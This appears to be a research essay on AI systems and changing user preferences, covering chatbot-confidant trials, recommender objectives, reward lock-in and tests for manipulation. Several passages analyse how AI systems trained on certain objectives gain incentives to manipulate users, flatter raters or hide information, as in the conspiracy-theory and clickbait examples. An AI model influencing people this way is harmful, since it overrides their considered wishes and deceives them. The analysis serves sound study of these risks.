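If the preference for AI is derived, people have always wanted the same things from a confidant and have learned that an AI provides more of them than they thought. The two short experiments give this some support. Before the chat, people's expectations about emotional support and being judged best predicted whom they chose. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected, and found it less judgmental. After talking to a human, people rated strangers 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, which could explain why many of them switched to preferring a human.

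The AI group's results are harder to explain. Their opinion of the AI's support improved a lot, but the share choosing AI hardly changed. Perhaps their opinion of human strangers changed as well, but the second set of ratings covered only the partner they had talked to. Or perhaps those who still chose a human accepted that the AI was supportive but cared more about something else, such as talking to someone who has had similar experiences.

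In the 28-day trial, the non-personal group used the same chatbot for the same number of days, so familiarity with ChatGPT alone can't explain the shift. Emotional support made up 43.1% of the personal group's conversations, or about 12 of the 28 if they had one a day, but only 9.6% of the open-ended group's, or about 3. Yet preference for AI rose by 9.5 points in the open-ended group, almost as much as in the personal group. A few good conversations may be enough to learn that an AI is good at emotional support, whereas a habit or a new taste would probably need more repetition. But these are averages, and a few people may have had most of the emotional conversations.

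In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that the 28-day results arose because good experiences of emotional support from AI led people to update their beliefs about what it can do, and these beliefs then changed their later choices. But only the short experiments measured those beliefs before and after, so this explanation is a reasonable guess for the 28-day trial.

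A trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, further supports the information account. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of three chatbots or to none. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed whatever the user thought, the neutral one presented several perspectives, and the challenging one questioned the user's views. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. On a seven-point scale, the gap between participants' inclination to seek advice from the AI and their inclination to seek it from friends and family was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and persisted for the three weeks, as one would expect if people quickly learned what the chatbot was like. A taste that developed through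 use should have taken longer to appear.

Their other experiments suggest that the underlying wish was there from the start. In one, people said that emotional support mattered much more to them in conversations with someone close than with an AI. In another, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt that it understood them best. They had no time to acquire a new taste, so it seems more likely that they already liked being understood and had found another way to get it.

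Some of the results fit this account less well. In the 28-day trial, the share of the personal group who ticked a human partner fell by 10.3 percentage points. Participants could choose both humans and the chatbot, so learning that ChatGPT is a good listener would be a reason to tick the chatbot, but not to stop ticking humans. Some may have thought the question asked for their favourite. Others may have come to want human company less when they had something personal to discuss, which new information about AI doesn't obviously explain.

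Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar. People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. Using the chatbot seems to have lowered the reward from seeing other people, and the satiation equations don't allow one option to affect another in this way. On the fixed reading, an evening with a friend is worth less in a history that also contains a very agreeable chatbot. On the change reading, people's standards for being understood have risen. They may also have enjoyed their time with friends as much as ever but rated it more strictly.

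The trials also differ on feeling understood, which fell over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues but rose over three weeks in the other, with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbots. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. But a designer who logged feeling understood as the reward would have seen an option's reward fall in one trial and rise in the other.

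New information probably explains much of why people turned towards AI for personal conversations, but it is a weaker explanation of why they turned away from humans.

### The missing advance ranking

None of these trials had people rank whole sequences of use at the start, so their results can't be used to test dynamic consistency. In the 28-day trial, participants said at the beginning and again at the end whom they would turn to now. Suppose a man ticked only "human" on the first day and only "chatbot" on the last. If he had been asked on the first day whom he would want after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, he might have said "the chatbot, if it turned out to be any good". His final answer would then follow from a ranking he already had. Or he might have said he would still want to talk to his sister, however good the chatbot was, in which case his preferences probably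 changed. His survey answers would be the same in both cases.

In their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in the future. The answers don't fill this gap, because they are predictions about behaviour. Someone trying to cut down on her use of AI companions could give a high number and wish it were lower.

It would also help to know what people do when they aren't paid to talk to a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. They may have grown tired of chatbots, found something better or decided that the habit was bad for them, and these explanations fit different readings.

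The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues also did not test whether the new preferences would survive a break. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, show that such a test is feasible. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased time spent socialising, and the reduction in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after participants resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the results may not carry over to people who use it for company. A similar trial could ask people before the break whom they would want to confide in after two weeks without AI, and ask again when the two weeks were over.

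## Choose which evaluation counts

Even if the tests tell the designer of the music app whether a listener's preferences changed, the app still needs a standard for comparing whole weeks in order to choose what to play. On the change reading, someone has to decide which of the listener's tastes, earlier or later, to use for scoring the weeks, while on the fixed reading the standard is the listener's own ranking of weeks, which someone has to find out.

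### Three scores for one week

If the model describes changing preferences, a designer can score each evening by the listener's tastes at the start (initial evaluation), on that evening (real-time evaluation), or at the end (final evaluation). Six jazz evenings leave her at θ = 6, where she rates jazz 14, so the week's score under final evaluation is 6 × 14 = 84.

| Week | Initial | Real-time | Final |
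|---|---|---|---|
| Six evenings of pop | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Six evenings of jazz | 12 | 42 | 84 |

The listener's high final score for jazz on Saturday is weak evidence that the app chose well, because she ends up preferring whichever week it plays. If she had heard only pop, she would have ended the week at θ = 0, still scored six evenings of jazz at 12, and preferred the week of pop.

A short trial of jazz also compares differently with a week of pop under the three scores. Two evenings of jazz and four of pop total 24 by her initial tastes and 26 by her real-time ratings, both worse than a week of pop, but 32 by her tastes after the trial, which is better.

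In the two-song example, each of the three scores gives a different picture again.

| Sequence | Initial | Real-time | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same song every evening | 36 | 21 | 18 |
| Alternating songs | 36 | 36 | 27 |
| One song five times, then the other | 36 | 24 | 33 |

Before the first evening, the listener is tired of neither song and rates both at 6. Initial evaluation applies those ratings to the whole week, so every sequence totals 36, and playing one song six times scores as well as any other sequence. This method handles satiation badly because it assumes she never tires of a song.

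Final evaluation leads to a stranger mistake. The sequence it ranks highest plays song B five times and then song A. After hearing A, she would happily hear B again, so final evaluation gives B that high rating on all five evenings she heard it, even though she was already tired of it on four of them. Only real-time evaluation ranks alternating between the songs highest.

### The user's own ranking

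On the fixed reading, the right standard is the listener's own informed ranking of histories, meaning how she would rank whole weeks if she knew what each would be like. She needs that information because on Monday she may badly underestimate how much she will enjoy Saturday's jazz. If she is dynamically consistent and has the same information throughout, she will give the same ranking on Monday and Thursday, so the app doesn't have to choose between her earlier and later tastes.

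Designers often use the sum of logged rewards instead. In the jazz example, that sum is highest for the week with six jazz evenings and lowest for the week with two. But a listener with stable preferences could still rank the week with two first, because she likes a little jazz among the pop, and her nightly ratings might not reflect that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* mentions that the philosopher James Griffin criticised the "totting-up" view of wellbeing, on which a life is as good as the sum of its moments. Some philosophers also think that the story of a life contributes to wellbeing in its own right. This seems less relevant to a week of music, but it could matter a lot for a system that helps someone choose courses or a career.

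The sum can even be higher for something the user would reject in every taste state. In an example from the same paper, an AI system can either influence a person or leave her alone. In her ordinary state, she rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once influenced, she rates them 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone by 5 points in both states. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone totals 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

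She may be happier in the influenced state, in which case the system benefits her by putting her there. But concluding this from the rewards assumes that a 20 means the same in both states. If the designer wants to know whether she would accept the trade, it would be better to describe both histories to her and ask.

### Putting θ in the state

We can avoid choosing between sets of tastes by treating θ as another fact about the situation, like the weather. A single, fixed reward function then gives jazz a 2 when θ = 0 and a 12 when θ = 5.

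*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that using a single function doesn't settle which evaluation counts. If the function scores each evening by that evening's θ, it is equivalent to real-time evaluation and needs the same defence. If it doesn't specify which θ to use, the designer still has to choose. A single function also discards information, because with only one score per situation it cannot record what Monday's listener thinks of Saturday's jazz. Such opinions can be important. For example, someone may be horrified now by the thought of being manipulated into contentment later.

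The argument succeeds against anyone who expects the notation to determine which evaluation counts, for much the same reason that Theorem 2 couldn't establish a fixed preference. But there is a good reply when a user's advance ranking is known. Suppose a listener with accurate forecasts ranked six evenings of jazz above six of pop on Monday, and again on Thursday. Putting θ in the state and adding up the rewards gives 42 for jazz and 30 for pop, which matches her ranking. The standard here is her own ranking, and the single reward function is just a convenient way to write it down.

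Her answers support this reply only for the two weeks she compared, but the reward function ranks all 64 possible weeks. The designer should check at least a few mixed weeks before trusting the rest of the ranking. If her ranking had reversed by Thursday, this reply wouldn't be available.

### Eight objectives

If there is no stable ranking, the designer needs another objective. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight. Several need a baseline, which is what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The table below assumes that without the app, the jazz listener would have played pop every evening, and the two-song listener would have left song A on repeat.

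| Objective | What it rewards | Jazz example | Two-song example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | High ratings by her tastes at each step | All jazz | Alternate |
| Final | High ratings by the tastes she ends with | All jazz | One song five times, then the other |
| Initial | High ratings by the tastes she starts with | All pop | Any sequence |
| Natural shifts | High ratings by the tastes she would have had at each step without the system | All pop | B every evening after the first |
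| Constrained real-time | High real-time ratings, as long as her tastes move just as they would have without the system | All pop | A five times, then B |
| Myopic | A high rating for the next step alone | All pop | Alternate |
| Privileged | High ratings by one set of tastes that the designer considers correct | Depends on the tastes chosen | Depends on the tastes chosen |
| ParetoUD | Doing at least as well as inaction by every set of tastes she could come to have | All pop | A every evening |

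"UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". If several policies pass that test, ParetoUD selects one of them so that any other passing policy that does better for some tastes does worse for others.

Some of these objectives resemble how companies already train AI systems, although the paper stresses that the matches rely on simplifying assumptions. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over a long period is close to real-time evaluation, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings is closer to final evaluation, because the raters judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore earn a better rating by flattering them or hiding something. Learning a user's preferences once, and then training a system to satisfy them over many conversations, is something like initial evaluation.

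Pop is the best choice for the jazz listener under five of the eight objectives, but that majority shouldn't settle the question. Pop is best under the myopic objective because everything after tonight is ignored. Initial evaluation covers the whole week but gives no weight to her later enjoyment. A short horizon also doesn't reliably prevent influence. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a high rating at once but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations, so a myopic system chooses clickbait and a system that plans further ahead avoids it.

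The results in the two-song column are more embarrassing. The obvious answer is to alternate the songs, but only the real-time and myopic objectives reliably produce it. The others go wrong because the model represents a listener who is tired of song A as someone with different tastes. If the designer instead records the last song as part of the outside world, the listener has a single reward function and all eight objectives lead to alternating.

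That is a strong practical reason to sort the causes of a changing reward before choosing an objective. Satiation counts as part of the circumstances. Treating her growing liking for jazz the same way would make jazz the best choice under every objective except the myopic one, but it would also mean assuming that her later enjoyment deserves full weight, which is the point in dispute.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

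*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* tests the objectives on an example in which an AI system can, at each step, show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary tastes. With his ordinary tastes, Bob rates inaction 10 and conspiracy theories −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates inaction −100 and conspiracy theories 100.

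| Policy | Initial | Real-time | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, nothing shown | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two steps, conspiracy theories shown | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| Three steps, nothing shown | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Three steps, conspiracy theories shown | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Under real-time evaluation, a system that plans two steps ahead leaves Bob alone. Converting him scores −100 at the first step and 100 at the second, for a total of 0, against 20 for inaction. With a third step, converting him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, against 30 for inaction, so the system converts him, even though he starts with the same opinions in both cases. Under final evaluation, the system converts him even if it has only one step, since the new Bob gives that step 100 and the old Bob would have given inaction 10.

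The paper proves a general version of the real-time result for cases with two taste states, no randomness and no way back once the person has changed. If the best average rating available after the change is higher than the best average without it, real-time evaluation favours the change when the horizon is long enough. This holds even if the initial loss is very large, because a longer horizon gives the system more steps to make up for it.

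Most people would probably side with ordinary Bob. But the paper gives another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates inaction 10 and a nudge −100. Once energised, she rates inaction −100 and a nudge 100. Some people will want the trainer to nudge her, but others will object that she has a right to be left alone.

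No general formula that uses only the ratings and how they change can both leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. This is a serious problem for a company that wants one objective for every user and every kind of content. The jazz example has the same basic pattern, with poor ratings early and high ratings later. To treat these cases differently, a designer needs facts that the ratings don't contain, such as whether the new tastes depend on false beliefs. That also bears on whether the influence is manipulative.

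### Lock-in

Initial evaluation protects Bob only if he has his ordinary tastes when the system learns them. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will score conspiracy theories at 100 from then on. If he later loses interest in them by chance, the system's best policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist again, even though he would now rate the attempt −100. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* calls this "reward lock-in".

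Periodically relearning Bob's tastes may not help, because he will keep asking for conspiracy theories as long as he believes them. The jazz listener has a milder version of this problem. If an app asks her every Monday what she likes and then plays it all week, she will be at θ = 0 every Monday and ask for pop.

A system can also have a reason to actively prevent tastes from changing. The paper describes a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which people enjoy a task more each time they do it. The human player starts out caring only about delivering finished dishes. Putting a single onion in a pot moves her tastes halfway towards caring only about onions. She may then deliver fewer dishes, which is a loss when judged by her initial tastes. A robot partner scored by those tastes therefore has a reason to block her from the onions, even when using one would raise the team's score. Likewise,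 if our listener could pick the music herself on some evenings, an app scored by her initial tastes would have a reason to hide the jazz.

Initial evaluation can also push people away from their starting tastes. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI assistant motivates him to write. He becomes a poet, finds he hates it, and rates every further step −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he wanted to be a poet at the start.

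Lock-in can occur even if the system never stops learning. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people whose personal assistants pull them towards a slightly outdated picture of their values. At each step, three things happen:

- The assistant's picture of the user moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values.
- The user moves a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture of her.
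- She also moves a fraction w of the way towards the values that best suit her circumstances, which drift at a speed v.

For a single user with no social influence, her values eventually trail behind the best ones by a constant distance:

lag = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant's pull, α is 0 and the lag is v/w. With the default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the lag doubles. Raising α to 0.5 makes it six times v/w. In this model, the gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. The assistant therefore seems to understand her equally well however strongly it holds her back, so she can't rely on misunderstandings to notice the problem.

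Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in circumstances. Simulated people with a weak pull (α = 0.1) soon adapted, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed far from the values that would have suited them and kept using their assistants heavily.

These results follow from assumptions, not from data about real users. The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values and that each environment has a best set of values, so any lag counts as a loss. Bob, however, might welcome a lag as protection. The model still shows that frequent updating isn't enough to rule out lock-in, because the assistant may be learning from values it helped preserve.

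### When caution means doing nothing

ParetoUD gives every possible set of tastes a veto. Ordinary Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, which seems right. Tired Diana vetoes the nudges. In the jazz example, the listener at θ = 0 loses 3 points for every jazz evening, so the app never plays any.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives one case in which ParetoUD allows the system to act. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but they all think that staying undecided is worst. An AI system may therefore encourage either career. The paper acknowledges that such agreement is often missing, and that inaction may then be the only policy that satisfies ParetoUD.

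What counts as inaction also matters. A music app has to play something, and if its default playlist were all jazz, the listener at θ = 6 would veto every pop evening. ParetoUD would then recommend six evenings of jazz. In this example, the cautious objective keeps the default the company chose, and that default isn't neutral. Constrained real-time evaluation also depends on the default, because it requires her tastes to develop as they would have under it.

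In the two-song example, an objection that would last one evening rules out song B for the whole week, even though alternating the songs would be an improvement. The default is song A on repeat, and ParetoUD rejects alternation because a listener who has just heard B would rather hear A.

### Von Weizsäcker's improving sequences

Economists have long worried about this problem. Von Weizsäcker compares preferences that depend on consumption to a measuring rod whose length changes with the table it measures. He proposes using a long-run ranking instead of looking for the best outcome overall. This ranking places one way of living above another if a person can move from the second to the first by steps that she prefers at the time.

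This has an advantage for a recommender app, which would need to determine only whether the listener prefers the next step. Its designers wouldn't have to assume that ratings from different taste states share a scale.

But in the jazz example, the proposal doesn't rank either genre above the other, because a listener used to pop stays with pop and a listener used to jazz stays with jazz. Suppose the app adds some soul jazz, which the pop listener rates 6 from the start, and a few evenings of it raise her rating of jazz to 8. She can now move from pop to soul jazz to jazz, preferring each to the last. Jazz therefore counts as better than pop, even though her tastes in pop and jazz are the same as before and only the catalogue has changed.

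Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that when people's starting tastes affect where they settle, they may end up with something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available. He leaves several of the resulting welfare questions open.

A bigger worry is that a series of small improvements can lead somewhere the person would have refused to go. A video site could move Bob from videos about medical errors to drug-company scandals to conspiracy theories, and he might prefer each new kind to the one before. The Improvement Axiom implies that people prefer such a path to staying where they are, but Bob, before his preferences changed, would refuse the first video if he could foresee the last. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that the social theorist Jon Elster criticised von Weizsäcker's assumptions on similar grounds, asking whose perspective should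 count and when it becomes paternalistic to rely on a later one.

Von Weizsäcker is also fairly untroubled by changes that people reject beforehand. He thinks market economies benefit from "preference entrepreneurs", who launch products that most people would have voted against but approve of once they have them. This is close to final evaluation and has the same weakness, because Bob would approve of his conversion too. The argument is more convincing for a new product in a shop, which people can choose not to buy, than for an app that selects what they hear next.

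### Pettigrew's weighted selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues instead that a person should choose by a weighted average of her past, present and possible future utilities. Tomašev and colleagues cite this view as part of the case against freezing people's preferences.

Suppose that on Monday the jazz listener gives her future self a weight of w and her present self the rest. Her present self scores the jazz week 12, and the self it would produce scores it 84. The weighted score is:

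12(1 − w) + 84w = 12 + 72w

Both the present listener and the one who hears only pop give the pop week a score of 30, so jazz wins if w is above 0.25. Past selves can matter too. Suppose she played the trumpet at school and would have given the jazz week a score of 60 at the time. With weights of 0.8 on the present and 0.2 on the future, jazz scores 26.4 and loses. If she moves 0.1 of the weight from her present self to her past self, jazz scores 31.2 and narrowly wins.

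Converting Bob scores highest only if his future self gets a weight above 0.55, however many steps the system plans for. With a weight between 0.25 and 0.55, the system would play the jazz and leave Bob alone, which is probably what most people want. Real-time evaluation doesn't protect Bob in this way, because planning one extra step changed the result.

Diana has the same numbers as Bob, but Pettigrew doesn't think the weights should depend only on numbers like these. He gives more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, for example by shared memories and values. If tired Diana also wants to be fit, her energised self may deserve more weight than Bob's conspiracy-believing self. This makes the proposal more flexible than a single formula for everyone, but someone still has to judge how closely connected two selves are.

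*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* calls Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward and raises two problems with it. The first is that a person who reconsiders her weights at every decision may not carry out her plans. Suppose our listener sets w at 0.3 on Monday. The jazz week scores 33.6 and the pop week scores 30, so she starts the jazz week. By Tuesday, her enthusiasm has faded and she lowers w to 0.05. Her present self now scores the five remaining jazz evenings 20, and her future self scores them 70, for a weighted total of 22.5. Five evenings of pop score 25, so she goes back to pop. One jazz evening followed by five of pop is worse than a full week of pop by initial, real-time and final evaluation.

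The weighted average can also count Bob's happiness twice. Ordinary Bob's rating of −100 may already reflect how much he thinks his happiness as a conspiracy theorist would matter. If so, giving extra weight to that happier Bob counts the happiness again, after ordinary Bob has considered it and decided that it isn't worth having. The weighted average also needs the ratings of different selves to share a scale, as the simple sum does.

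Pettigrew wrote mainly about people making decisions for themselves. An app that sets the weights for its users could justify either week of music by moving w slightly above or below 0.25, and a company that earns more from one of the weeks would have an incentive to do so. It would be better to ask the listener on Monday how much weight she wants to give her Saturday tastes. Her answer would reflect her Monday tastes, so her present self would be deciding how much her future self counts. But people do this whenever they sign up for a course or start saving for retirement, and most of us would rather make that decision ourselves than leave it to an app.

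## Judge whether a policy manipulates the user

An app can give a listener the week of music she would have chosen and still treat her badly in the process. To judge whether it manipulated her, we need to know how it led her to that music as well as what she heard.

Suppose four music apps each play jazz for six evenings while the listener's ratings rise from 2 to 12, so their reward logs are identical.

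- The Open app describes a week of jazz and a week of pop on Monday, including the poor early evenings, and she agrees to the jazz.
- The Welcome app plays the jazz without explaining its plan. If it had explained, she would have agreed.
- The Unwelcome app also plays the jazz without explaining its plan. If it had explained, she would have refused.
- The False Notice app tells her that pop is unavailable this week, which isn't true.

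Most people would say that the False Notice app manipulates her and the Open app doesn't. The Welcome and Unwelcome apps are harder to judge. Someone with only the logs couldn't tell any of the four apart.

### Two tempting inferences

A change in a user's preferences doesn't by itself show that an app manipulated her. On the change reading, the Open app altered the user's tastes, but she agreed to it, and a good music teacher also alters tastes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier work on recommenders for equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good for them. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) includes a similar exception in its formal definition of a "manipulation externality". When one agent's action shifts another's preferences,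 the shift doesn't count if people anticipated it, paid or compensated for it, or had rights that governed it.

An app can manipulate someone without changing her preferences. On the fixed reading, the False Notice app may even have given the listener the week she ranks highest, but it deceived her to do so. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, and point out that true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about recent crashes, and you want to stay alive just as much before the conversation as after it.

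The fixed reading can make this inference look better than it is, because U(h) ranks sequences of music. All four apps play the same sequence, so each gets a utility of 42. The listener's preferences can rank the Open app above the False Notice app only if they cover how the music came to be playing. Many people care about that, and a modeller can include it in the description of a history, but a utility calculated from the reward log leaves it out.

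The two readings do affect what she could complain about.

| App | Fixed reading | Change reading |
|---|---|---|
| Open | It carries out a ranking she already had | It changes her tastes with her permission |
| Welcome | It carries out her ranking without asking | It changes her tastes without asking, though she would have agreed |
| Unwelcome | It gives her a week she ranks lower, or one she would have refused by mistake | It changes her tastes against the wishes she had on Monday |
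| False Notice | It deceives her, whichever week she ranks first | It deceives her and changes her tastes |

However, the fixed reading is more plausible for a listener who agrees on Monday and is still glad on Saturday than for one who would have refused on Monday but approves on Saturday.

The Welcome and Unwelcome apps could run the same software and show the same screens. If neither company had any idea how its listeners would answer, they differ only by luck, and it would be odd to call just one of them manipulative. But if the company behind the Unwelcome app had surveyed its listeners, found that most would refuse, and removed the explanation for that reason, its silence would be a way to avoid their refusal. So we need to know what the company had reason to expect, as well as what the listener would have said.

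### The personal trainer

Even ratings from every taste state can't settle whether an influence is manipulative. Diana welcomes her AI trainer's nudges to exercise only once she is energised. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, yet many readers who would protect Bob from the tastes he ends up with will trust the tastes Diana ends up with. When she is energised, she even wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, knowing that she won't want it then.

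One reply is that the model is incomplete and a better one would record whatever makes the two cases different. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* accepts that its comparison of Bob and Diana depends partly on missing information. But it doubts that designers could collect everything relevant, especially through ratings, since two people can give the same rating for very different reasons.

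Changing Diana's story without changing her ratings can show which facts matter. Suppose her employer installed the trainer to cut its insurance costs, or the trainer gets her off the couch by falsely claiming that a friend is waiting at the gym. Most people would probably think worse of the nudge in either version. The first changes who the trainer works for, and the second changes whether Diana knows what is going on. Researchers have proposed several tests for manipulation, which differ in how many of these facts they use.

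### Comparison with no influence

The simplest test compares the user with how she would have been without the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses this comparison to define influence. A policy influences the user if it changes the probability of any path her taste state could take, compared with a policy of doing nothing. All four music apps influence the listener by this definition, because without them she would have heard pop and stayed at θ = 0. The definition correctly identifies influence, but it doesn't distinguish objectionable influence from other influence.

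Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, nevertheless tried to reduce manipulation of simulated users by penalising departures from a baseline. They made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. They then trained recommenders with and without a penalty for doing so.

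The penalty added two scores to the usual one, which measured how well each item fit the user's current tastes. The added scores measured how well the same items fit her initial tastes and the tastes she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The researchers called the shifts under this random recommender "natural". All three scores had equal weight.

| Tastes used for scoring | Short-term, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-term, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
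|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the highest score by users' current tastes, 7.49, but only −0.08 by their initial tastes. Someone tracking only engagement would have considered it a success. With the penalty, its score by current tastes fell to 5.28 and its score by initial tastes rose to 6.21.

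This is good evidence that a recommender trained for long-term engagement can increase engagement by changing people's tastes, at least where designers have made that an effective strategy, and that a penalty can stop it from doing so. It is much weaker evidence that the penalty made users better off, because the researchers judged the penalised recommenders by the same three scores they had trained them to raise.

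A real company would also have to estimate its users' tastes. When the researchers did this with a model trained on users' past choices, the unpenalised long-term recommender scored 1.28 by initial tastes, although its true score was −0.08. The model still ranked the penalised recommender well ahead overall, but someone relying on it would have underestimated how poorly the unpenalised one served users' initial tastes.

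The random baseline is a bigger weakness, because even a random recommender can have large effects. Suppose an app plays jazz or pop with equal probability each evening. The listener prefers jazz after two evenings of it, and the chance that she hears at least two is 57 in 64, or 89%. So in the "natural" course of events, about nine in ten listeners would come to prefer jazz.

The penalty would also stop the jazz plan. Six evenings of jazz score 42 by her current tastes, 12 by her initial tastes and, on average, 27 by the tastes she would have had with the random app, for a total of 81. Six evenings of pop score 30 by each of the three, for a total of 90. An app with this objective would play pop, even to the Open app's listener, who had agreed to the jazz.

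Ashton and Franklin soon made a similar complaint in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). They called the reasoning behind the penalty promising but its execution lacking, because some users welcome the changes that a recommender causes. Some of the original researchers became more cautious too. In the 2023 paper on manipulation, Micah Carroll and his co-authors asked whether the absence of a recommender means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all. They also asked what to do if users would have become more polarised on their own. By 2024, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* treated natural shifts as one of eight flawed objectives, because it gives up on helping people change in better ways than they would have anyway and can still reward undesirable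 influence.

### Approval before and after

Another approach lets the user decide. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice looks without removing options. A nudge passes if the person would judge herself better off afterwards, given good information and time to reflect.

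L. A. Paul and Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that a nudge can pass this test by changing the person's values so that she approves of it. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they add that the test has no single answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

Pettigrew argues that the obvious repair, requiring approval both before and after, isn't enough. He imagines two people whom the government nudges to adopt a child. The table shows how much each person values life with and without the child.

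| | Before: child-free | Before: parent | After adopting: child-free | After adopting: parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 12 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | 120 | 128 | 8 | 12 |

Happy Parent prefers the child-free life beforehand, so the nudge fails the repaired test. Unhappy Parent prefers parenthood at both times, so the nudge passes. But it takes Unhappy Parent from a life worth 120 to one that ends up worth 12, and Pettigrew thinks this makes the nudge illegitimate.

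He solves this with the weighted average of present and future selves from his earlier book. With three-quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 for Unhappy Parent. Remaining child-free scores 120, so the new test blocks the nudge. For Happy Parent, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining child-free. The test also requires approval after the nudge, which Happy Parent gives, so it allows the government to nudge this person into parenthood against their present preference.

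Pettigrew's test is therefore stricter in one case and more lenient in the other. The leniency is awkward because he introduced Happy Parent as someone it seemed wrong to nudge. Happy Parent might reasonably adopt after giving some weight to a future self, but that doesn't obviously entitle a government to nudge them.

Whether the Unwelcome app is legitimate depends on how much weight the jazz listener gives her future self. If she gives that self a quarter of the weight, as in Pettigrew's examples, the jazz and pop weeks tie, so giving it slightly more would make the app legitimate. Pettigrew acknowledges that many people have never settled on such weights, so an app is unlikely to learn them.

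On the fixed reading, the app can ask a well-informed listener at any time, but its choice of question matters. The False Notice app's listener may be glad she heard the jazz and still resent the lie. Pettigrew makes the same point about people who want to make their own decisions, even bad ones. The test should check both whether they are glad of the choice and whether they are glad that someone nudged them.

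Pettigrew also stresses that the test is hypothetical, so nobody has to ask the person. That is sensible for a government, which can't interview every citizen in ideal conditions. It is harder to justify for a music app, which could ask the user on Monday in two sentences. The Welcome app's only defence is that she would have agreed, and a company that profits from the answer isn't a good judge of whether that's true.

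### What she wants to want

Someone can enjoy a film and wish that she didn't, or dislike exercise and wish that she liked it. Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones unless it learns about these preferences about preferences, which they call meta-preferences. The kinds they distinguish include views about one's present tastes, about the tastes one would like to have later, and about how one's tastes change. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them because he is missing out on many dishes. Someone may also be happy to pick up a taste from a friend but not from an advertisement.

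This explains why the Open app's listener agrees to the jazz even though the pop week is better by her Monday tastes. She may want to become someone who likes jazz. The Unwelcome app's listener might want that too, but refuse to let an app change her tastes.

The standard model cannot represent what someone thinks of moving from θ = 0 to θ = 6, because R_θ(s, a, s′) records only how she rates an event while in one taste state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* lists this as a limitation and suggests letting the reward function score the transition between taste states as well. Under the fixed-preference reading, a modeller could instead include the sequence of her taste states in each history and let her rank the histories as usual.

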